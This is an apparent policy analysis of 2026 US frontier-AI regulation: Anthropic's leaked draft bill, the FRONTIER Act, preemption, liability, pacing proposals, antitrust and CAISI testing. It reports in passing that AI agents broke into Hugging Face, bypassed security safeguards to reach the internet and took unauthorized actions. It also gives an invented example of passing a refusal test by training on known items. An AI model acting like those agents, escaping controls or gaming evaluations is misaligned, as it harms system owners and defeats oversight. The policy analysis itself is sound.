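| What is the added cost? | Outside evaluations, six-monthly risk reports, stronger security and a possible ban on releases | A limited wait, yearly audits, technical assessments and published findings | Certification, or the loss of markets and models |
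| How does it vary with size? | Fines rise with revenue; evaluations weigh most on companies just above the money limits | Mostly fixed, so heaviest for a start-up releasing its first top-tier model | Probably lightest for companies with large legal and security teams |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Exempt developers such as Cohere, and foreign firms beyond the agency's reach | Leaders that already work with CAISI | Companies that obtain a certificate early |

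Anthropic's framework would bind Anthropic and its richest competitors more tightly than any state law now in force, but would not apply to most challengers. OpenAI's blueprint would bind OpenAI less tightly, and its effect on newcomers will be unknown until someone sets the threshold. The certificate Altman proposes gives critics the strongest grounds for suspicion, because a company that failed to obtain one could lose customers as well as time.

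## Proposals that lighten the proposer's own load: preemption and liability

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16, 2026, after the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. David Sacks attacked the bill that month for covering too many companies, while AI safety advocates thought it would restrain Anthropic too little. Both complaints could be right, because a law can cover many companies and require little of each.

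The draft included preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A preemptive law can reduce a developer's overall burden even if it adds new duties, provided the state duties it displaces were heavier or would soon have become so.

### What Anthropic's draft would do

The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

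The test is hard to meet because all of these conditions must hold at once. A model that could help someone build a weapon over two years might threaten enough deaths but not pose an imminent danger. A model involved in intrusions like those Anthropic disclosed in July would stay on the market unless the next intrusion threatened harm on the required scale.

To act against a model that met the test, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its own case, whatever an independent evaluator had already found. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy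 group Encode, pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The requirement to consider the harm of blocking a model would probably help the leading companies most, since a developer with hundreds of millions of users can point to far more disruption than a challenger can.

No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours. The draft would displace state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

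### The two House bills

Congress already had a stricter text, the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 the sponsors introduced the draft's core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

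The FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish reports on its models and report serious incidents, even if it has no revenue. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest, roughly five companies, must hire a licensed organization to assess them continuously.

The bill's emergency power is its biggest addition to the June draft. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final order 90. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

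| | Great American AI Act (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Frontier developers, with safety frameworks required above $500 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for larger ones | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, by Sacks's account |
| Who checks them? | Licensed auditors | Yearly auditors for large developers; licensed organizations for the very largest | Evaluators who register themselves and need no license |
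| Can Commerce set standards for evaluators? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who can stop a model? | No new emergency power | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
| Which state laws does it displace? | Those "specifically regulating the development" of a model, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Those on the same three subjects, plus state attempts to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

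Anthropic's draft is closer to the FRONTIER Act than some of the criticism suggests. Both use the same figures for deaths and damage as California's law. Under both, the Commerce Department would be the only part of the federal government that could act against a model on these grounds. The FRONTIER Act applies this limit even to the president.

The important difference is that the department could stop the model first under the FRONTIER Act and then defend its order at an expedited hearing, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model would remain available until a judge agreed to block it.

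The other large difference concerns evaluators. In July, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had already criticized the Illinois audit law in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He argued that auditors paid by AI companies will compete to cause their customers the least trouble unless a regulator licenses them and sets minimum standards. He did not blame the Illinois legislators, because he thought no state had the capacity to run such a complicated program. Anthropic's draft would have moved the program to the federal government, which has the capacity, but would not have let it set the standards. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that evaluators would sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

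The Great American AI Act would have let Commerce set a minimum quality for the frameworks developers publish, and Anthropic's draft left that power out. This choice is hard to explain as an attempt to hold back competitors. Bullock describes the framework xAI published to comply with California's law as "barebones", so a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would have kept the power. Anthropic's draft would instead have let a developer with a thin safety program look for a lenient evaluator.

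### How the draft compares with Anthropic's June framework

In June, Anthropic wanted the government to rate evaluators, whereas the October draft let them register themselves. The requirement to go to court first was not new, since it was already among the limits Anthropic had offered legislators. But the June version would have let an agency act on a significant risk found by the evaluator, while the October draft required an imminent risk and made Commerce prove it again.

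*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft did not match the company's intentions on preemption. Cimino wrote that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and that any override should be narrow, "even scalpel-like". He thought common federal rules made sense for disclosing test results and reporting incidents, but that states should keep an important role in areas such as setting standards for evaluators and regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

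The draft went beyond this by displacing state laws on third-party evaluation and stopping states from suspending models over catastrophic risk. It would probably have displaced the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic supported. Supporting a strict state bill while asking Congress for a federal one can be good tactics, since state laws give Congress a reason to act, but it makes much less sense when the federal law would be weaker.

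Anthropic's general position had been more consistent. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. A company can oppose preemption that offers nothing in return but accept it as part of a trade, so the question is whether the October draft offered enough.

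### Protection from rivals or from the government

Hashim thought the draft served Anthropic's business interests and could prevent stronger rules later. Because it would have displaced state laws and left Commerce unable to set standards, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the system. Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", argued that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

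Anthropic had recent reasons to fear a government that could switch off its models. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock took no position on whether the order was wise but criticized its shaky legal basis and lack of due process. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

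These events support the best defense of the draft's weak shutdown power. An official who can stop a model on his own authority can also use that power against a company he dislikes, or obtain favors by threatening to use it. The threat would be serious, because a 45-day suspension would cost Anthropic about $800 million if the new model would have raised its sales by 10%, as in the earlier illustration. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" and that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so strict that the government could never use the power.

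Cimino compared the draft to how urgent workplace dangers reach a court. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He took the risk of political abuse seriously, but wanted a formal power to take a model down immediately, with a quick court challenge afterward. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, and its time limits and hearing address much of the concern about abuse.

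Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. If so, it would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June. It would have strictly limited the new, more orderly procedure while leaving the improvised one available, a poor result for both Anthropic and the public. A court might have read the ban on action by other agencies more broadly, but a company worried about political abuse should have wanted the text to be explicit.

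Hashim preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. The draft's duties in these areas would have cost Anthropic money, so the draft was not simply a request for less regulation.

Anthropic's account of the draft changed after the leak. A spokesperson first said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days, Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. On December 7, Amodei said he had not read the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports his explanation that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and that the team had gone too far by writing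 a complete document with overly broad preemption. He said the company's position had not changed and that he would join the lobbying himself.

A mistake by the policy team plausibly explains the preemption clause, particularly given Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill. It is a less convincing explanation for the court procedure, which Cimino defended in principle after the leak. Congressional staff had no way to know that the chief executive hadn't read the text, so they would reasonably have treated it as what Anthropic was prepared to accept.

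### OpenAI, liability and campaign money

In Illinois, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for severe harms. A developer would have qualified for protection if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI already published such reports, so the bill would have required little new of it while protecting it from its largest potential lawsuits. Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have qualified just as easily.

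A limit on liability saves the largest companies the most money, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a model causes $20 billion in damage. A developer worth $1 billion would lose everything, while one worth $500 billion might have to pay the whole amount. Full protection would save the small company $1 billion and the large one $20 billion. The small company might still value the protection more, since it would otherwise go bankrupt. Under full protection, the victims would bear the loss whichever company caused the damage.

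Anthropic's opposition counts in its favor because the company was turning down a benefit. According to Cimino, Anthropic's federal draft would also have left state common law on liability in place. OpenAI's record in Illinois is more mixed than SB 3444 alone suggests, since the company also supported SB 315, the law that requires yearly audits.

In arguing for a single national standard, OpenAI repeats the objections it raised in California and Massachusetts, that national security risks are a federal matter and that separate state rules fragment oversight. Bullock favors strict rules but supports a version of the first argument, because the federal government has far more expertise and money for this work than any state. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* agrees that frontier development suits uniform rules, but notes that development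 is hard to separate from deployment when companies keep changing models after release.

Any trade of state laws for federal duties has a timing problem. Khan found that the main duties in OpenAI's federal blueprint depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. If Congress displaced state laws immediately but the federal duties had to wait for those methods, developers would face neither in the meantime. A related risk in the FRONTIER Act is that state laws could remain displaced even if a court struck down the new federal duties, because nothing in the act ties preemption to them.

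AI investors and executives have given large sums to promote a national standard. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who prefer one federal framework to separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Both groups work on elections generally, so these sums do not measure spending on preemption. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations do not measure OpenAI's spending.

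### Who saves when fifty sets of rules become one

Whether a patchwork of state laws hurts startups most, as supporters of preemption often say, depends on which laws Congress displaces. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty states each adopted a different frontier law costing a covered developer $1 million a year. If one federal law costing $2 million a year replaced them all, each covered developer would save $48 million a year.

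| Annual revenue | Yearly saving | Saving as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million, exempt from the state laws | 0 | 0 |
| $600 million | $48 million | 8% |
| $65 billion | $48 million | about 0.07% |

Federal preemption of state laws most helps companies just above the exemption threshold, relative to their size, and makes little difference to the largest companies. An exempt startup gains nothing, because the state laws did not apply to it, and it could lose if the federal law did.

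The saving today is much smaller than in this example, because only three states have frontier laws and their requirements largely overlap. The large developers would gain far more from blocking future state laws, such as the one proposed in Massachusetts. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling".

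Broader preemption would do more for small developers. The Great American AI Act would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and has no exemption for small companies. But most startups build products on other companies' models and would still have to follow state rules on how businesses use AI.

Bullock called the June draft harmful on balance because its preemption was so broad. He thought it would be "a very reasonable compromise" to preempt only state laws on catastrophic risk in exchange for strong federal laws. The FRONTIER Act later moved in that direction. The narrower trade is better for safety, but it concentrates the savings among the companies that the state frontier laws cover, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

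### Cost check

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Preemption of state frontier laws | SB 3444's limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, by Sacks's account | Developers that the state laws now cover | Developers of frontier models |
| What is the added cost? | Outside evaluation and stronger security, minus the state duties that disappear | Negative, mainly because states could not pass stricter laws | Negative for any company that already publishes safety reports |
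| How does it vary with size? | Evaluation is partly fixed, but a developer could choose a cheap evaluator | The saving is largest relative to revenue just above the exemption | The largest companies save the most money |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | The leaders, slightly, since a court would hesitate to block a widely used model | Nobody in particular, since it slows no one | Nobody in particular, since it slows no one |

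Anthropic's draft would have restricted Anthropic less than the FRONTIER Act and would have done little to keep challengers out. The evidence suggests that Anthropic was protecting itself from the government, and the draft's weak evaluation rules would have eased the burden on its competitors too. SB 3444 was a clearer case of a developer supporting a lighter burden for itself, because OpenAI would have gained legal protection in return for documents it already published.

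## Slowing the leaders: the pacing proposals of autumn 2026

A developer can build its next model while the last one awaits testing. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI went further and proposed limiting how fast the leading labs develop new models, which they called "pacing". Such a limit should constrain the leading company most, and by September Karpf thought that company was Anthropic.

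AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability are developed, within one country or internationally. The term became popular after a summer of accidents. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions of its own. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours.

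### Amodei's September plan

On September 12, Amodei set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

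1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
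3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone and asked governments to require it of the other labs. The evaluators matter for the rest of the plan because a lab has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so he evidently did not expect Anthropic to lose its position under the plan.

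The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it on September 29, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord added almost nothing to what Anthropic had already promised, and it did not limit how fast any company could develop AI.

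### Five principles for a law

Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation on November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026) explains in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, and has five parts:

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
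- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory at every frontier company.
- A "speed limit" would make a company wait before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

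The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This power goes well beyond Anthropic's leaked October bill, which would have required a court to find that a catastrophe was imminent before the government could stop a model. Amodei also wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and he called for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

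During the waiting period, a company could sell a new model that had passed its tests but could not use it to improve the company's technology. That work could continue with people and older models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the proposed text in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and calls the idea promising. Based on its modeling, his group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland would make the wait longer.

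### What Anthropic did alone

Anthropic had already paused some of its work over the summer. For several weeks, it stopped training unreleased models in the riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings where models learn by trial and error. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic disclosed the pauses.

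The November steps were broader. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, automated filters that detect misuse.

| Step | Until when | What it costs Anthropic |
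|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Ongoing | Staff time and exposure to criticism, but little money |
| No general release of new frontier models | Until the misuse classifiers improve; no date | Sales of the delayed models |
| Pretraining of the next generation postponed | January at the earliest, instead of November | At least six weeks on that model |
| No use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training each one | Slower research for two weeks per model |
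| Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security, and over 100 more moving | No date | Work on new capabilities |

The pause in releases is probably the most expensive in the short run. In the earlier illustration, where a new model raises Anthropic's sales by 10%, each month of delay costs about $540 million. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise shows only that investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

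Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, since a six-week delay to a product can matter a great deal to the company selling it and very little to the overall pace of research. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would matter more for safety if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

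Anthropic called these steps experiments and did not promise to make them permanent. The wait it adopted is also much shorter than the one it recommends for everyone. On this point, at least, the law it proposed to Congress would require more than Anthropic already does, adding 46 to 76 days to its current wait.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI had paused first. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it built monitoring that automatically pauses a model if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorization. Axios reported that both companies were also offering models to selected partners first and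 slowing some releases.

Two weeks without reinforcement learning is a modest loss for a company of OpenAI's size. The September delay was probably a larger loss, because it affected the models OpenAI most needed to compete with Anthropic. Both measures followed failures at OpenAI, whereas Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

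OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted the labs to agree on these limits and to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

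A ceiling affects competition differently from a waiting period. The leader reaches the ceiling first and has to stop until the safeguards are ready, while everyone else can keep advancing. If the stop lasts three months, a lab three months behind catches up completely. However, if each company could move on as soon as its own safeguards were good enough, the lab with the best safety program would wait least. Amodei's fifth principle would work this way, and it is the one most likely to favor Anthropic over its peers. Lifland's group would prefer to limit the computing power a company may use for AI research, a rule that would probably most constrain the companies with the most chips.

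### Two labs, three months apart

An example shows whom the speed limit would bind. Suppose two labs each need six months to build a model with full help from their previous one, and the leader is three months ahead. The rule keeps each new model out of research for three months, during which the lab relies on an older model and works at half speed. The lab does one and a half months' worth of work in that time and needs another four and a half months to finish, so each generation takes seven and a half months instead of six.

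The table shows the leader's advantage, in months, when the follower finishes each model.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both labs wait | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the leader waits | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | –1.5 |
| Only the follower waits | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |

When both labs wait, the leader keeps its place but finds it harder to pull far ahead, because its three-month lead is a smaller part of a longer generation. This effect grows if AI makes research faster. If each generation needed only three months of work, a leader without the rule would be a whole generation ahead. With the rule, a generation would take four and a half months, and the leader would be two-thirds of a generation ahead.

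The follower catches up if only the leader has to wait, which depends on how Congress words the law. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to models that "advance the frontier". If a law used that test and compared each model with the best one anywhere, a follower that only matched the leader's last model would not have to wait. It would catch up at the third model and face the same wait as the leader from then on. If the law instead compared each model with the same company's previous one, both would wait and the follower would never close the gap this way. This choice could affect competition more than whether the wait is 60 or 90 days.

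A follower not covered by the rule would catch up at the same point and then overtake the leader, which is the difficulty with China. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At the speeds in the example, a Chinese lab that didn't wait would need two and a half to five years to catch up, or less if AI shortened each generation. An American law could therefore work for a while without Chinese participation, but not indefinitely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and so probably requires an international agreement.

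The example also suggests why Anthropic adopted 14 days and not 90. At half speed, a 14-day wait sets a lab back about seven days per generation, so a three-month lead would last about thirteen generations. A lab that waited 90 days alone would lose the same lead in two. Anthropic's peers were not holding back in the same way. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

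### Agreements between competitors

Companies could also try to coordinate without a new law, but an agreement among competitors to produce less may violate American antitrust law. Senators had sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", meaning building a lasting barrier against competitors (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

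*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists very different kinds of cooperation, including shared reports of safety incidents, joint testing, common technical standards and an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Felstead argues that fear of prosecution may discourage even useful cooperation, and proposes legal safe harbors and clearer guidance. The main antitrust concerns he examines are limits on output, price fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging sensitive commercial information.

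A joint pause raises the concern about output most directly. If all the leaders delay their next models together, the profitable early months that Dean Ball described last longer, and each company can keep charging more for its current model. Customers pay these higher prices even if the companies' only motive is safety. A cartel is normally hard to sustain because each member gains by cheating, but the embedded evaluators that make a slowdown verifiable would make cheating easier to catch. Talks about when to train and release models would also reveal each company's plans to its competitors.

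Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit by customers alleging that the four companies coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Altman and Musk had publicly welcomed the plan in Amodei's September essay, but their support was not itself an agreement to withhold a product. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes another way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel.

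A broad antitrust exemption is the hardest part of the pacing agenda to defend. If a statute sets the waiting period, companies can obey it without needing permission to agree with one another. They may need some protection for sharing incidents and test results, but a narrow safe harbor could provide it. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination existing law allows. The best argument for a broad exemption is that a voluntary agreement could start sooner than Congress would act. Even then, a government agency could set the length of the pause and let smaller developers continue, which would leave the leaders less room to protect themselves from competition. Without such limits, Aidan Gomez's complaint about "a cartel by any other name" is a serious one.

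### Karpf's and Sacks's objections

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but described the September plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". He argued that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, and would revise the proposals if they got in Anthropic's way. The company's history partly supports the second point, since in February it dropped its pledge to pause, and it treats its newest steps as experiments.

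Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that the government requires bank supervision and enforces it with fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, he wrote, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that while doing similar work will eventually apply for one. He compared the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron before its collapse.

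The November essay partly answers this concern. If evaluators had a legal right of access, Anthropic could not shut them out when it disliked their findings. That right would not settle who pays them or stop them from taking jobs at the labs. METR did publish findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The findings supported the case for restraint but could also please an investor, so they are a weak test of METR's independence.

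Karpf's claim about comparative advantage fits the evaluators better than the speed limit. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, but its head start over OpenAI was small because OpenAI had also worked with METR after the Hugging Face break-in. No lab was much better prepared than the others to wait 60 to 90 days, and waiting requires no team of lawyers. Scientific American reported a different suspicion, that Anthropic's warnings draw regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing toward it. That would be an odd strategy for burdening competitors, since Anthropic would attract much of the scrutiny itself.

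David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down, and he wanted harm handled through lawsuits rather than an approval regime. His call to slow down is partly fair, because a company that believes its work is dangerous doesn't need a law to stop. Anthropic did slow down somewhat, but the example above shows why a leader would take only small steps alone. Amodei replied to the point about lawsuits in November, saying that existing liability should remain in full and that complying with a new law should not protect a company from it. He did not think liability was enough by itself, and Mowshowitz quotes that passage and agrees. A waiting period, unlike a lawsuit, applies before any harm.

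### Cost check

| | Embedded evaluators | Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Ceilings tied to safeguards | Broad antitrust exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Companies at or near the frontier | The same, when they train a much more capable model | Labs that reach a set capability | Companies that join an agreement |
| What is the added cost? | Little for Anthropic; new access and disclosure for others | Slower research after each model, including 46 to 76 more days of waiting for Anthropic | A stop of unknown length | None; it removes a legal risk |
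| How does it vary with size? | Partly fixed, so heavier for a small frontier lab | The same number of days for everyone covered, but the most lost progress where AI does most of the research | Heaviest for the leader, unless it has the best safeguards | The largest sellers have the most to gain from less competition |
| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Labs already used to outside review | Developers outside the rule, including Chinese labs | Followers, until they reach the ceiling | The companies in the agreement |

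The speed limit would bind Anthropic more than any of the company's other proposals, while challengers behind the frontier would not have to wait. It would mostly preserve the current ranking among covered labs, which suits a leader more concerned with keeping its position than extending its lead. The antitrust exemption would not restrict its backers in this way, and Congress could pass the speed limit without the exemption.

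## Seats where tests and standards are written

Amodei's speed limit would apply only to much more capable models, so someone would have to decide how to measure capability and how large an increase counts. Legislators usually leave such details to an agency or a technical committee, and the people best able to help often work for the companies that must obey the rule. A company that helps can gain an advantage even from a rule it dislikes, because it learns the details early and can argue for the methods it already uses.

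### Government testing

CAISI, the federal testing body, works through voluntary agreements with individual companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI on May 5, 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without them.

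Britain's AI Security Institute has similar access. In 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early access to their models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave government testers direct access to its misuse classifiers' scores and kept in daily contact with them during critical phases.

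In return, a lab gets skilled attackers who look for its weak points before criminals find them. It also learns what government experts consider dangerous and how they measure it, which could help it pass a test without becoming safer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model passes if it refuses at least 95 of 100 harmful requests. Two companies' models each refuse 90% of unfamiliar harmful requests. One company saw 60 of the 100 requests during earlier joint testing and trained its model to refuse all 60. It can expect to score 96 (60 plus 90% of the remaining 40) and pass. The other company can expect to score 90 and fail, although its model would resist a new attack equally well.

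No public evidence shows that a lab has done this with CAISI's tests, and a bad result has no automatic legal consequence today. The advantage would matter more if testing became compulsory, which OpenAI wants once CAISI is strong enough.

The five companies with announced agreements do not include Meta, Amazon or smaller developers such as Cohere. CAISI can test open-weight models without an agreement, because anyone can download them, and it evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025. But a developer whose model is tested this way gets no private warning before release and no chance to explain how its safeguards work. Outsiders may also have lost a way to learn the government's methods. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations.

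### The June 2026 executive order

White House officials also briefed executives from three of CAISI's partners, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in late April on the Trump administration's plan for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

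That change could save Anthropic over $1 billion per model if the company would otherwise have held the model back for the full 90 days. In the earlier illustration, a month's delay costs it about $540 million, and the wait would be 60 days shorter. A start-up that needed a review would also benefit from the shorter wait, since it might run out of money in 90 days.

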